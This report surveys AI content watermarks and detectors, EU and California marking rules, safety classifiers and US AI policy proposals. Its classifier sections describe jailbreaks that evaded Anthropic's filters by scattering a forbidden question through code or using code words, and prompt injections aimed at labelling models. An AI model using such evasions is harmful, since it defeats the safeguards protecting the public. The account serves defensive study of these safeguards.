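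Unmarked content can only be checked with a forensic detector, which looks for traces that AI tends to leave. In a picture these might be statistical patterns among the pixels. In text they are habits of style, such as the overuse of "quietly" that Anthropic cites in Claude-like models. Pangram is a commercial example. Forensic detectors need no key or cooperation from the developer, so they can catch the output of open-weight models that a watermark check would miss.

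Forensic detectors provide a much weaker basis for trust than watermark detectors. A watermark detector's false positive rate can be calculated from the randomness of the key, but a forensic detector's must be estimated from tests on samples of human and AI work. That rate can change when new models appear, or when the detector is used on writers unlike those in the samples. Suppose a school checks 2,000 essays that students wrote without AI. A forensic detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 20 of them, while a watermark detector that reports only scores above z = 4 would probably flag none.

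The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) judges forensic detection not yet mature enough to meet the legal standard. It allows companies to offer forensic detection as an extra and to limit the results to verified experts. A forensic score is a reason to check further, for instance by looking at an essay's drafts, but it is weak grounds for punishing anyone.

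### Public and secret detectors

Anyone can check a C2PA signature without being able to forge one, because signing and checking use different keys. Most watermarks lack this property. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that in the simplest green-list schemes, the green list is itself the secret key. If a company published the list, every newspaper and teacher could test a text without asking permission. But forgers could also put the company's mark on text that its model never wrote, and people trying to hide a text's origin could confirm that the mark was gone. This is a clear example of the wider dispute over whether public tools help attackers more than defenders.

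Companies mostly compromise by keeping the key private and letting people check individual files. Anyone can check an image in the Gemini app, and OpenAI released a similar tool in 2026. These services don't reveal the key, but they give forgers the same answers as journalists. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest ordinary security measures, such as limiting the number of queries.

Text detectors are less accessible. Anthropic has a free public checker for files, but offers its text detector only in a private preview for approved organisations, which include regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational bodies. The EU code permits this restriction because results for text are less reliable and could mislead people. That worry is reasonable, but the restriction means a university may be able to test a student's essay when the student can't. The code helps the student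 somewhat by requiring the detector to provide, on request, a signed copy of its result with a time-stamp and a hash of the text it examined.

If a detector is secret, outsiders also have to take the company's word for its accuracy. Neither of Anthropic's public explanations gives an error rate. An audit by Desyatirikov, a researcher at ITMO University in St Petersburg, shows how hard it is to learn much without the key. In September 2026 Desyatirikov tried to confirm Anthropic's statement that Claude Fable 5.1 marks its text. Desyatirikov had the model write out a phrase ending in a string of digits and then choose one of four words, usually fruits. A watermark should bias that choice in a direction that depends on the digits just before it.

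A published version of this test found no watermark on Fable in ten different set-ups, though it readily found one that Desyatirikov had placed in a small open model. The test could plausibly have missed a watermark on Fable, because SynthID doesn't mark a word if the same preceding context has already occurred, to keep repetition from becoming visible. If a company's software counts the user's prompt as earlier text, a test that asks the model to copy digits from the prompt measures exactly the words that carry no mark. Desyatirikov confirmed this on the open model but doesn't know whether Anthropic's software works that way.

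A redesigned test did find a shift in Fable's choices that was absent from two Claude models then listed as not watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some strings of digits more than others, which violated a condition set before the test. Another open model, with no watermark, showed a shift just as large. Desyatirikov therefore recorded the result as inconclusive. Anthropic later watermarked the other two Claude models, and one of them developed a shift like Fable's without refusing any requests, which makes the watermark the most likely cause. If it takes this much work to establish that a watermark is probably present, outsiders are unlikely to be able to measure the official detector's error rate unless Anthropic lets them use it.

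One proposed solution is a watermark with two keys, like a C2PA signature. The company would mark text with a private key and publish a second key that can only check for the mark. The public key would not help anyone forge the mark. But a common kind of digital signature is 512 bits long, and each word choice can carry very little of it, so the text would have to be long. A few edits could spoil the signature unless the design added spare information to repair it, which would take even more text. People trying to remove the mark could also still use the public key to check whether they had succeeded.

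Bontcheva and colleagues make the more modest request that detectors be easier to find. A fact-checker with a suspicious picture has to upload it to each AI company's checker in turn, as IPTC, the standards body for the news industry, points out. The code requires signatories to fix this by 2 February 2027. They may use a "signpost", a simple public mark that identifies the right detector without exposing the key behind the main watermark. They may instead build a shared detector or agree on a standard way to pass queries to one another. All of these methods make a detector easier to find, but the company still controls the result. The code also encourages, but doesn't require, work on detectors that recognise several companies' content and run on the user's own machine.

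### Marking duties in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, and to make it detectable as AI-generated. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. Organisations that use AI must tell the public about deepfakes, which are AI-made or altered images, audio or video that people could take for genuine. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

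The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. It generally calls for both signed metadata and a watermark because no single technique meets all four legal requirements. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and companies don't have to mark very short passages. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Bontcheva told Euractiv the threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, came out of discussions with major providers and that quality suffers only below it.

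By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, and 103 of them had signed the part on marking. The European Commission's list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It doesn't include SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, or the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Companies that serve the European market without signing the code must still follow the law, and they have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

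California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free public detection tool, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The act doesn't cover text, according to the National Law Review. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* lists a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Californians will still encounter watermarked text, because Anthropic has no durable way to limit its watermark to one region and applies it worldwide.

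| Date | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Marking and labelling duties begin | Large generators must mark images, video and audio and offer a free detector |
| 2 December 2026 | Grace period ends for AI systems already on the market in August | |
| 1 January 2027 | | Large platforms must detect and show provenance data; sites that host models may not knowingly offer generators that don't mark their output |
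| 2 February 2027 | Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together | |
| 1 January 2028 | | New cameras and recorders must offer to embed a disclosure |

The rule for hosting sites is the most direct attempt to reach open-weight generators. According to Mondaq, it covers any site where Californians can download a system's code or weights, whether or not they pay. The rule could make unmarked generators harder to find on large sites, but it can't remove copies that people already have, and users may still be able to turn off the marking after downloading. Under the EU code, open-source developers need only say in their documentation that users should leave metadata marks in place, while other signatories must forbid users to tamper with them.

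### What reaches the reader

A mark helps readers only if the site that displays the content keeps the mark and makes it visible. A picture may pass through an editing program, a publisher's content system and an advertising agency before it reaches a social network, and DLA Piper notes that any of them can overwrite the metadata or make it unreadable. The EU code tells AI companies to preserve marks on material that users feed into their systems, but it only encourages signatories that run social networks or search engines to preserve marks on those services.

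Starting in January, California will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data, show users whether AI made or altered the content, and let them view or download the data, according to CalMatters' *AB 853*. Until then, companies largely decide for themselves whether to keep that data. Uuk cites Romain Digneaux of the software company Proton, who points to existing AI labels on Instagram and TikTok. Those labels are weak evidence that the platforms preserve marks, because the person who posted the video can also add a label.

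There is less evidence on how labels affect readers than the legal effort would suggest. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge told Politico, in a remark that Uuk relays, that engagement with media drops significantly once people know that AI made it. A drop in engagement (clicks, comments and shares) could mean that people have become more careful or that they find AI content less interesting, so it doesn't establish that a labelled falsehood persuades fewer people. The EU tested its icon on users in several member states and found ways to make it clearer, but a reader can understand a label and still believe the picture. Polls on whether people want labels don't show whether labels make falsehoods less persuasive either.

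Labels could also make unlabelled content look more trustworthy than it is. A reader who expects AI pictures to be labelled may mistake an unlabelled one for a photograph, when it could have come from an open-weight model or lost its provenance record during an upload. If Pasquarelli is right about engagement, publishers who depend on clicks also have a reason to omit the label when they think nobody will check.

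## How safety classifiers work

Safety classifiers judge what a text contains, whereas a watermark identifies the company whose model wrote it, regardless of content. Companies use classifiers to block dangerous chatbot answers, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Developers also train the chatbot itself to refuse requests for such answers, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get around this training. A classifier is a separate check that can still block the answer when a jailbreak succeeds.

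### Checking the prompt and the answer

An input classifier scores a user's request before the chatbot answers it. Blocking a request at this stage saves the computing power needed to generate an answer, but a request that looks harmless can still lead to a harmful answer. An output classifier scores the answer. Chatbots display long answers while they are still writing them, so the output classifier has to keep scoring the text as it grows and cut it off if the score gets too high. A forum can use the same kind of classifier on its members' posts.

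François and colleagues note that most companies that sell access to closed models build in some filtering of this kind. People who run an open-weight model on their own server have to add it themselves, which is one reason people want classifiers they can download.

The operator decides what happens at each score. A forum might publish posts that score below 0.3, block those above 0.9 and send the rest to a moderator. A chatbot's user won't wait for a moderator, so chat companies need an automatic option between answering and refusing. For example, when the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag a request, a less capable model answers it.

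A small error in setting a classifier's threshold can create a lot of extra work for human reviewers. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that catches 90% of phishing messages and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, which sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts. If the true false positive rate is 1.5%, the analysts receive 750. The paper tests a remedy called conformal calibration. The operator scores a set of harmless examples that the developers kept out of training, then sets the threshold so that about 99% of them score below it, with a small adjustment for the number of examples. This keeps the false positive rate near 1% as long as live traffic resembles the examples, but it doesn't make the classifier better at distinguishing harmful messages from harmless ones.

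### Fixed categories and written policies

Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, set the pattern for open safety classifiers. Meta retrained a language model to label prompts and answers using a built-in list of harms, such as violent crime and hate speech. Llama Guard is now in its fourth version and has many competitors. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares 11 classifiers, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, so each service can choose how strict to be about blocking that content.

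To build a classifier of this kind, developers collect thousands of examples, and people label each one according to whether it violates a policy. The classifier learns which features separate the two groups, but developers don't give it the policy. It is fast and cheap to run, but if the policy changes, developers have to label examples again and retrain it. Its built-in list of harms may also omit content that a particular site needs to remove. For example, a video game forum might want to remove posts that advertise cheating software, which is not on any standard list.

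*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tries to fix this without retraining, by checking a classifier's decisions against the operator's written rule. In the best case, this check caught 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had let through. The paper also tests an alarm for new kinds of harm that get past Llama Guard 3. The alarm went off in all ten runs that contained new harms, but typically only when they made up about 6% of traffic, much later than most services would hope. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs that contained nothing new.

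A different approach is to give the classifier the written policy along with every item it labels.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two classifiers that work this way, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which have roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and both handle only text.

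OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and the content to label, and returns a label with its written reasoning. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which OpenAI wrote with ROOST, recommends four parts for a policy: instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, descriptions of what does and doesn't break the rule, and a few borderline examples. The game forum's policy might define cheating software, forbid links to it, and allow complaints about other players who use it. The forum can ask for only a 0 or 1, for the number of the rule a post breaks, or for a short explanation as well. If members find a loophole, the staff can rewrite the rule and apply it to the next post.

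The guide advises policy writers to avoid words such as "usually" and to state which rule takes priority when two conflict, which would also be suitable advice for a handbook for human moderators. Early tests suggest that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, although the models can handle about 10,000. An operator can put several policies into one request, but each added policy makes the labels slightly less accurate.

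The models are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company trained this tool by rewarding labels that matched those of human experts. The public models have an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. Unlike the Llama 3.2 licence, it has no limit on the number of users and no list of forbidden uses, though OpenAI adds a separate usage policy. A site can run the models on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send its members' messages to OpenAI.

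OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. The first, an internal test, gave each model several policies at once. The second used a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, and the third used ToxicChat, a public collection of messages that people sent to a chatbot. The results of the last two are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and are high only if both are high.

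| Model | Every policy label correct | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% score comes from a strict internal test, which counts an item as correct only if the model gives the right label under every policy, so accuracy on a single policy may be much higher. If there were ten policies and the model's errors on them were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would get all ten right on about 46% of items (0.926¹⁰). With three policies, the same score would mean about 77% accuracy on each. OpenAI hasn't published the number of policies, so nobody outside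 the company can convert the score into accuracy on a single policy.

Retraining for classification raised the larger open model's score from 32.5% to 46.3%, slightly above gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI's leading general model at the time. The smaller model did nearly as well as the larger one on the internal test and slightly better on ToxicChat, which helps organisations with little computing power. Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI kept for itself, was the most accurate tool on the internal test, but the gap between it and the open models was much smaller on the two public datasets.

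OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard does from a policy alone. It also acknowledges that writing out the reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to run the models on everything a large site receives. A site with years of labelled spam would therefore probably do better to train its own spam filter. The policy-based models are more useful for a new harm with few examples or a rule that changes often.

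Results in the same report suggest that a spammer might be able to mislead the models by ending a post with an instruction to label it harmless. OpenAI ran a similar test in a chat setting. The system message told the model not to write "access granted" unless a secret condition held, and the user tried to make the model write it anyway. The larger safeguard model passed 72.8% of these tests and the smaller one 51.2%, and both did worse than the ordinary gpt-oss models. OpenAI considers this less important in a tool that end users don't talk to, but end users write the posts that the tool labels, including the users who most want to mislead it. The test didn't use moderation policies, so the failure rate on real posts could be higher or lower.

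The written reasoning can include invented content or misdescribe the policy, so a moderator handling an appeal should check it against the actual rule.

### A cheap filter before an expensive model

Services save compute by running a lightweight filter on every message and sending only some messages to a slower reasoning model. Suppose the filter uses 1 unit of compute per message and the reasoning model uses 100. If the filter sends 2% of messages to the reasoning model, the average is 1 + 0.02 × 100, or 3 units per message, compared with 100 if the reasoning model labelled everything.

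Using two stages saves computation but lowers recall, because the service blocks a harmful message only if both stages flag it. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful messages that reach it, together they catch 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Operators can recover most of the loss by lowering the first stage's threshold. If the first stage could catch 99% of harmful messages by sending on 5% of traffic, average computation per message would rise to 6 units and combined recall to about 94%. The extra false alarms at the first stage use computing time, but users don't notice them unless the reasoning model also flags the message.

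OpenAI uses this arrangement for biology and self-harm. Small classifiers with high recall find the conversations that touch on these subjects, and Safety Reasoner examines only those. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing in some of the company's launches. In some cases, OpenAI gives the user the answer while Safety Reasoner is still checking it, and intervenes afterwards if necessary. Intervening afterwards is reasonable for spam but would be too late for a weapon recipe. ROOST's free rules engine, Osprey, can do the first stage without a model. It handles clear cases with simple rules and calls gpt-oss-safeguard for ambiguous ones.

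### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic also starts from written rules but uses them to create training data. It writes a "constitution" that describes allowed and forbidden content, has a language model generate examples of both, and trains a classifier on them. One rule might allow help with college chemistry homework and forbid help with making chemical weapons. The finished classifier runs without the constitution, so it is faster than a model that works through a policy each time. However, changing the rules requires new examples and retraining. Anthropic has published the method but has not released the classifiers.

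The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. The estimate is rough because that is only about 19 more refusals.

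Further testing exposed two kinds of attack that this version missed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered the words of a forbidden question through a piece of computer code, where the input classifier didn't recognise it, and told the model to put the question together and answer it. Other attackers had the model write in a private code, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", which looked harmless to an output classifier that had no access to the prompt. These attacks also make the model less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science, one lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, but another lowered it only to 49%. An attacker who kept searching might find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

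Anthropic responded in three steps. It first replaced the input and output checks with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the prompt. This made the private code easier to detect but took 50% more computation. The company then put a smaller classifier in front, which sent about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Finally, it replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe. A language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every word it writes, and the probe calculates a score from a weighted sum of them. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

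The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The combination performs better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier share fewer mistakes than two ordinary classifiers would. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was built for, so a company running a different model couldn't use Anthropic's. However, anyone with an open-weight model can train their own.

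| System | Computing cost compared with the older system | High-risk attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate input and output checks | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

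The clearest improvement is in cost. The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

The gain in blocking is harder to judge. Testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an attack counted as "high-risk" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system, they found one high-risk attack. At the older system's rate they would have found three or four, so luck could explain part of the difference. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Government testers in Britain and the United States have also attacked various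 versions, and a company can allow such testing without publishing its classifiers.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as 87% lower than before, comparing it with the 0.38% from 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured an older-style system, it refused only 0.073% of live queries. Compared with that system, the reduction is about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two versions before it. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the share of queries wrongly refused could be below 0.05%.

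These figures are all for classifiers with a narrow target, and wrongful refusals became a bigger problem when Anthropic widened the target. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with cautious safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests. The company said the safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. At first they blocked nearly all biology requests. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

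Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the correction made two months later. The company spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts, and generated new training data before retraining the classifier. Biology interventions fell by about 85%, mostly because people could now ask about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to a weaker model. In September, Fable 5.1 reduced cybersecurity interventions by about 60% per coding session. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of this to a policy change that let users search for software vulnerabilities but not write programs that exploit them.

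Anthropic lost some goodwill over wrongful refusals. The founder of a company that routes requests among AI models told Axios that customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic still uses these safeguards on its current public model, but organisations with legitimate work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for a version with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

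### Benchmarks and languages

Anyone can test a classifier they can download, and several groups did so in 2026. *Exstill* (2026) compared four public classifiers with a new one, Polyglot-DC2-Guard, on 72,229 items in six languages. The new classifier wrongly flagged 9.8% of harmless content, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. Polyglot-DC2-Guard's developers ran the comparison, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

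All of these models have high false positive rates. On a service where 1% of messages are harmful, only about 5% of the messages flagged by a classifier with 90% recall and a 17.8% false positive rate would be harmful. Benchmarks usually contain more borderline items than ordinary traffic does, so the false positive rate on a live service would probably be lower. Still, an operator who downloads one of these models would be unwise to let it block messages automatically before testing it on their own traffic.

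Scoring choices also affect benchmark results. For classifiers with a "controversial" label, *Exstill* counts the label as safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gives the better score, but an operator has to choose in advance. A classifier that flags nothing has a perfect false positive rate, so *BabelSafe* highlights low rates only among classifiers that catch at least half of the harmful items. Benchmark labels can also be wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a small open-weight classifier trained from a constitution, found many harmless prompts labelled as harmful in a standard English benchmark. A classifier that lets such a prompt through is scored as having missed a harm. HaloGuard's developers also reported scores with corrected labels, but they had a product to promote when they decided which labels were wrong.

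Testing is weakest in languages other than English. In 2025, François and colleagues listed the shortage of multilingual benchmarks among the main gaps in safety work. Researchers have since produced more, but many are translations. PolyGuardPrompts, one of the most widely used, covers 17 languages by translating an English test set. It can test whether a classifier recognises a familiar threat in Portuguese, but it won't contain an insult that only Brazilians use.

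*UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers with policies that reflect African cultures and languages. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model had an F1 score of 97.26 when everything was in English. Scores across the classifiers were highest in English, and the paper warns that English results give a false picture of protection in languages with little training data. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss-safeguard in different languages, but it used general knowledge questions in a chat setting. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85.3% of these correctly in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. This suggests weaker moderation in Yoruba, but it doesn't show how often the model misses harmful content.

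Safety classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests in one language because they hardly recognise that type of harm in any language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested Google's ShieldGemma on requests for misinformation in eight languages. ShieldGemma flagged none of the requests in Igbo, 2% in Nepali and only 6% in English. Better Igbo training data would do little to fix this. A model that takes a written policy might do better if the operator includes a rule on misinformation.

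Jailbreaks sometimes work better in English than in languages with little training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found this in 22 of the 61 configurations it tested across ten languages. The study examined chatbots' own refusals, without separate classifiers. Bad translations of the test prompts accounted for some of the most extreme results, so a benchmark can exaggerate or hide a gap between languages.

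Classifiers can work almost as well in other languages as in English when developers have made training data for those languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) trained a separate classifier for English and for each of ten South Asian languages, using general examples, examples adapted to local culture, and jailbreaks. On users' prompts, the English classifier had an F1 score of 0.864, and the others ranged from 0.836 for Tamil to 0.851 for Marathi. The gap was somewhat wider on chatbots' answers, where Gujarati scored 0.812 and English 0.849. A service that used this method for all ten languages would have to maintain ten extra classifiers and identify the language of each message before choosing one.

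## Which measures organisations and governments support

Groups that lobby on AI mostly ask for laws, so they write less about safety tools than about legal duties that might lead companies to use them. Both camps support some of these duties, but they also use the same words, such as "testing" and "transparency", for proposals that would affect a developer very differently.

### Five platforms compared

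The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) sets out its programme in nine "pillars" in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. The White House published its own legislative framework on 20 March 2026. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, counts just over 30 recommendations in the framework's three pages and finds many open to interpretation.

On the sceptics' side, the Center for AI Policy's *The Elite Eight* (2025) lists proposals that the group, which worries mainly about catastrophe, considered useful and politically feasible. More recently, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other groups sent a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. The signatories include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, whose main concern is catastrophe, as well as Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, which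 campaign for consumers and children.

In the comparison below, the Action Fund's positions come from this letter. Public Citizen's come from the letter and from the group's criticism of a House bill in June 2026, which Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* quotes.

| Measure | Andreessen Horowitz | White House | Center for AI Policy | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Public Citizen |
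|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection | Supported | Supported | Not stated | Supported | Supported |
| Action against deepfakes and fraud | Supported for fraud; deepfakes not stated | Supported | Not stated | Not stated | Supported |
| Content marking | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Misuse information sharing | Supported | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
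| Government testing of dangerous capabilities | Supported | Supported | Supported | Not stated | Not stated |
| Published safety frameworks | Not stated | Not stated | Supported | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mandatory tests before release | Not stated | Not stated | Supported for the most capable models | Supported for advanced models | Supported for advanced models |
| Developer liability | Conditional | Opposed for other people's misuse | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
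| Pauses | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

"Not stated" means only that a group took no position in these documents. The Future of Life Institute, for example, called for a pause in 2023, but the letter it signed in 2026 contains no such request.

Child protection has the widest support, though the groups want different things. Andreessen Horowitz would keep children under 13 off AI services unless a parent consents. It would also give parents of teenagers controls such as usage limits and blackout hours, and require providers to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. The firm opposes blanket bans on use by minors. The White House wants age checks, parental controls and "features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm". It did not name any features, so a classifier that stops sexual conversations would qualify, but a simple warning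 might too. The White House also told Congress to avoid open-ended liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, goes further in a draft bill that would bar minors from using AI companions and give chatbot developers a legal duty of care.

On fraud, Andreessen Horowitz mainly wants the government to enforce existing law and give the agencies that bring cases more money and technical staff. The White House wants to strengthen police work against scammers who use AI to impersonate people. It also suggests that Congress consider protecting people from unauthorised copies of their voice or likeness.

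None of the five platforms includes a position on content marking, and Kraus lists it among the subjects the White House left out. Legislators in the EU and California have required marking, but these platforms provide no evidence that either American camp supports it.

Competitors that share information risk breaking antitrust law, so Andreessen Horowitz wants exceptions that would let AI companies warn one another about people who use their models for cybercrime. The Center for AI Policy proposes requiring developers to tell the government when hackers break into their systems. That would help protect models from theft, but it wouldn't alert other companies to a customer who misuses a model.

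Andreessen Horowitz accepts that people can sue over AI under existing law, but it wants judges to consider whether the defendant had good-faith safeguards suited to its industry and size. A developer could then cite a working classifier in its defence, which would give companies a financial reason to install one. The White House wants to stop states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed a draft law that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

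### "Model facts" and risk frameworks

Andreessen Horowitz and the Center for AI Policy both want developers to publish information about their models. The venture firm compares its proposal, "AI model facts", to the nutrition label on food. Developers would state who built a model, when it was released and what period its training data covers. They would also list its intended uses, the kinds of input and output it handles, the languages it supports, and its licence or terms of service. Less powerful models would be exempt.

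A developer whose model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon could answer all of these questions without mentioning that ability. The Center for AI Policy instead wants developers to publish a risk management framework explaining how they manage risk, who is responsible and what they do to prevent serious harm.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would turn this idea into law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a large developer would have to set thresholds for catastrophic risk, secure its model weights and plan for incidents. It would also have to explain how it decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally. An independent auditor would check each year whether the company was following its framework, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

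"Model facts" would help customers choose a product. In a framework, a company makes promises that an auditor can compare with what it later does. The company could still set itself easy thresholds, so the FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements.

Andreessen Horowitz argues for keeping disclosure short because rules that force companies to publish more than plain, uncontroversial facts may be unconstitutional, and because paperwork burdens startups more than large companies. The burden on startups is a weak objection to the FRONTIER Act's framework rule, which would apply only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The constitutional objection is harder to answer, because a company's estimate of catastrophic risk is a judgement rather than a plain fact like its model's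 release date.

California already requires large developers to publish such frameworks and comply with them. Kraus thinks this rule is a likely target of the White House's proposal to stop states from regulating AI development. The March framework contains no federal rule to replace it.

### Measuring a risk and blocking a release

The camps hold similar positions on government testing but differ on what should follow a bad result. Andreessen Horowitz wants a technical federal office to test models for abilities that matter to national security, such as helping with chemical attacks or evading human control. The White House wants security agencies to have the expertise to evaluate models. It also told Congress not to create a new federal body that writes rules for AI.

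Suppose testers find that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Under Andreessen Horowitz's proposal, officials could use the result as evidence for a later rule, but the developer could still release the model immediately. The Center for AI Policy would make release depend on the result. Independent experts would have to evaluate any model above a certain level of capability, and the developer could deploy it only after showing that it was secure.

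The Center for AI Policy says industry supports making proof of security a condition of release, but in the statements it quotes, companies endorsed only weaker measures. Anthropic called for the government to develop strong testing capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, wanted national security testing to continue, and Google asked for standard industry protocols.

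The FRONTIER Act would keep release as the default but let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The government would therefore have to show that a model was dangerous, whereas the Center for AI Policy would have the developer show that it was safe.

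For the largest companies, the bill adds a government-licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organisation. The auditor could examine unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

By September 2026 some Republican leaders were discussing stronger powers than the White House had proposed in March. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. It would also let the government block the release of certain models, though companies could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much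 power the government would have. Cruz had supported the White House framework in the spring, so the division between the camps can change within a few months.

In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) announced in December that a revised FRONTIER Act would let the government pause a single company's models if that company fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. Neither Trahan's bill nor any of the five platforms includes an industry-wide pause like the one the Future of Life Institute requested.

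### The Take It Down Act and the EU ban

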